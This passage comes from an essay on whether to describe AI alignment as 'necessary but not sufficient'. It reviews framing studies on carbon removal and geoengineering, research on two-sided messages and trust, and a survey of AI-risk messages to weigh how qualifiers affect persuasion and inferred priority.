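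"Do both" includes the other condition, as the list does for alignment. Readers can see that removal isn't enough, but they can still think it will contribute the most. Markusson and colleagues therefore want writers to state how much each measure can contribute and which comes first, which adds an explicit claim about priority. They support this with examples, not experiments, and accept that careful wording alone won't stop people from using removal as an excuse for delay.

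Sloot and Bostrom's *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,891 people in the United States. Direct air capture filters carbon dioxide out of the air. Some participants read that it was essential for limiting climate change, and others read that the need for it would depend on how far countries cut emissions. A control group read neither text. Participants then said whether the country should use the technology on a large scale, and divided a single budget between it and renewable energy and efficiency.

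People who read "essential" gave no more money to removal than the other groups did, though they should have if they heard the word as "top priority". On a seven-point scale where 4 meant an equal split and lower numbers meant more for renewables and efficiency, the average was 3.60 after "essential", 3.60 after "dependent" and 3.63 in the control group. With over 950 people in each group, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The wording also didn't reliably change how strongly people expected air capture to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

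"Essential" lowered support for the technology, although Sloot and Bostrom had predicted that it would raise it. Among participants who read nothing else about the purpose of air capture, average support was 4.18 after "essential" and 4.50 in the control group. The drop was concentrated among people who weren't worried about climate change, and "dependent" had a similar effect on them. They may have disliked being told that removal is needed, whatever the wording.

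Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the inference from "necessary" to "top priority", and its result is evidence against the idea that the word "necessary" alone is enough to produce that inference. But participants saw one short text while trying to reach a paywalled article, and nobody asked them whether air capture would be enough. People may also be more likely to neglect international coordination on AI when a speaker stresses alignment, because coordination is less familiar and harder to picture than renewable energy.

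Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, found that learning about some kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening to their 984 participants, which in turn lowered support for cutting emissions. Members of the same team later ran two more experiments and found no such loss of support for climate policy, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

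The wording may matter mainly when it is extreme. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that some descriptions of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) reduced support for cutting emissions among both conservatives and others. Merk and Wagner then tested messages about carbon removal and about reflecting sunlight on roughly 340,000 Facebook users. Few messages changed people's willingness to support a large environmental charity, except those with extreme messengers and framings. Wagner says in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that sensible descriptions don't have such effects and that vested interests matter far more than public opinion.

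The speaker can also matter more than the wording. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American voters read about reflecting sunlight, described as either a complement to other climate measures or a substitute for them. Their support depended much more on whether the information came from their own party than on which description they read.

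According to The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal, most newspaper articles on carbon removal follow the advice of communication researchers, for example by stressing the need to cut emissions. So journalists can keep a qualifier when it is a standard part of the subject. A researcher who adds "but not sufficient" to a single press release about alignment can't rely on such a convention.

### Does a qualified warning persuade less?

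Campaigners may worry that they will lose support if they admit the limits of alignment. The most closely related research compares one-sided messages, which give only the case for something, with two-sided messages, which also mention the case against.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 107 such comparisons with 20,111 participants. The average correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading people was −0.002, so neither kind had an advantage on average. Results varied widely, though, and O'Keefe and Hoeken would expect the correlation in a new comparison to fall anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. If half of all listeners were persuaded, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that the two-sided message persuaded nearly two-thirds of its listeners and the one-sided message just over a third. A campaigner can't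 assume that her message will match the average.

The speaker seems to benefit from answering the objection she raises. Outside advertising, two-sided messages tend to persuade slightly better than one-sided messages if they answer the objection, and slightly worse if they don't. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, the average disadvantage of leaving it unanswered was a correlation of at most 0.05.

"Solving alignment won't be enough" may lead listeners to ask why they should bother working on alignment, though it isn't quite an argument against doing so. A speaker can answer them in the same sentence: "Solving alignment won't be enough, but if we don't solve it, nothing else we do will save us."

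Qualifications can also earn trust. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive texts with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. British readers trusted both versions of a text on Covid-19 vaccines about equally, and which version they read made no reliable difference to whether they intended to get vaccinated. For a text on a new nuclear power plant, readers trusted the balanced version slightly more (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale). In both experiments, the balanced text gained most trust among people who were sceptical at the start.

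But readers of the persuasive nuclear text supported the plant more, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues hadn't measured support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text won people over or the balanced one put them off. The balanced texts also differed from the persuasive ones by far more than a single qualifier. The balanced text on vaccines was 542 words long, and the persuasive one was 289. If the pattern carries over to AI, a witness facing doubtful legislators has good reason to include the limits, while someone collecting signatures may lose some by including them.

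*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that tested messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

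Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The theme mattered more than tactics such as telling a story or appealing to consensus.

Because people had to choose between messages, the scores show only which messages did better than others. A message about extinction could be persuasive and still lose to one about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents chose the messages they found compelling, and the study didn't record what they did afterwards. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one unpopular message lowered the average for mental health.

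The test didn't measure what people inferred from a message, so it can't show whether they take alignment to be the main bottleneck or whether a qualifier would prevent that inference. If the choice of theme matters more than the tactic, a campaigner who drops "but not sufficient" to sound more urgent probably gains little with the general public. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so adding misuse to a warning about alignment might make it more compelling.

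A list of conditions can legitimately weaken a call to action. A listener who thinks alignment is all we need will assume that raising its chance of success by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 points. In the invented example, where misuse prevention has an 80% chance of success and coordination has a 40% chance, the same work adds only 3.2 points. Mentioning only alignment made the work look about three times as valuable as it was, so a listener who becomes less enthusiastic after hearing the full list has corrected a mistake.

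### When the speaker wants to be heard as setting a priority

Some campaigners will object that they want listeners to think alignment comes first. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", because listeners react badly to a speaker who seems ashamed of her views. Following this advice doesn't require dropping every qualifier, since someone can say without embarrassment that alignment is vital and that it won't be enough.

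A campaigner who believes that alignment should get more money than coordination has no reason to prevent the priority reading, but she should still state her ranking outright. If she only hints at it, people who trust her will adopt it without hearing her reasons, and people who disagree will have no explicit claim to challenge. If she has never compared the two, she is gaining support from a belief she can't justify, and her critics may point this out later.

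Listeners may also infer a different priority from the one the speaker has in mind. A donor moved by Yudkowsky and Soares's warning might fund an alignment laboratory, when Yudkowsky and Soares would rather she pressed her government for a halt.
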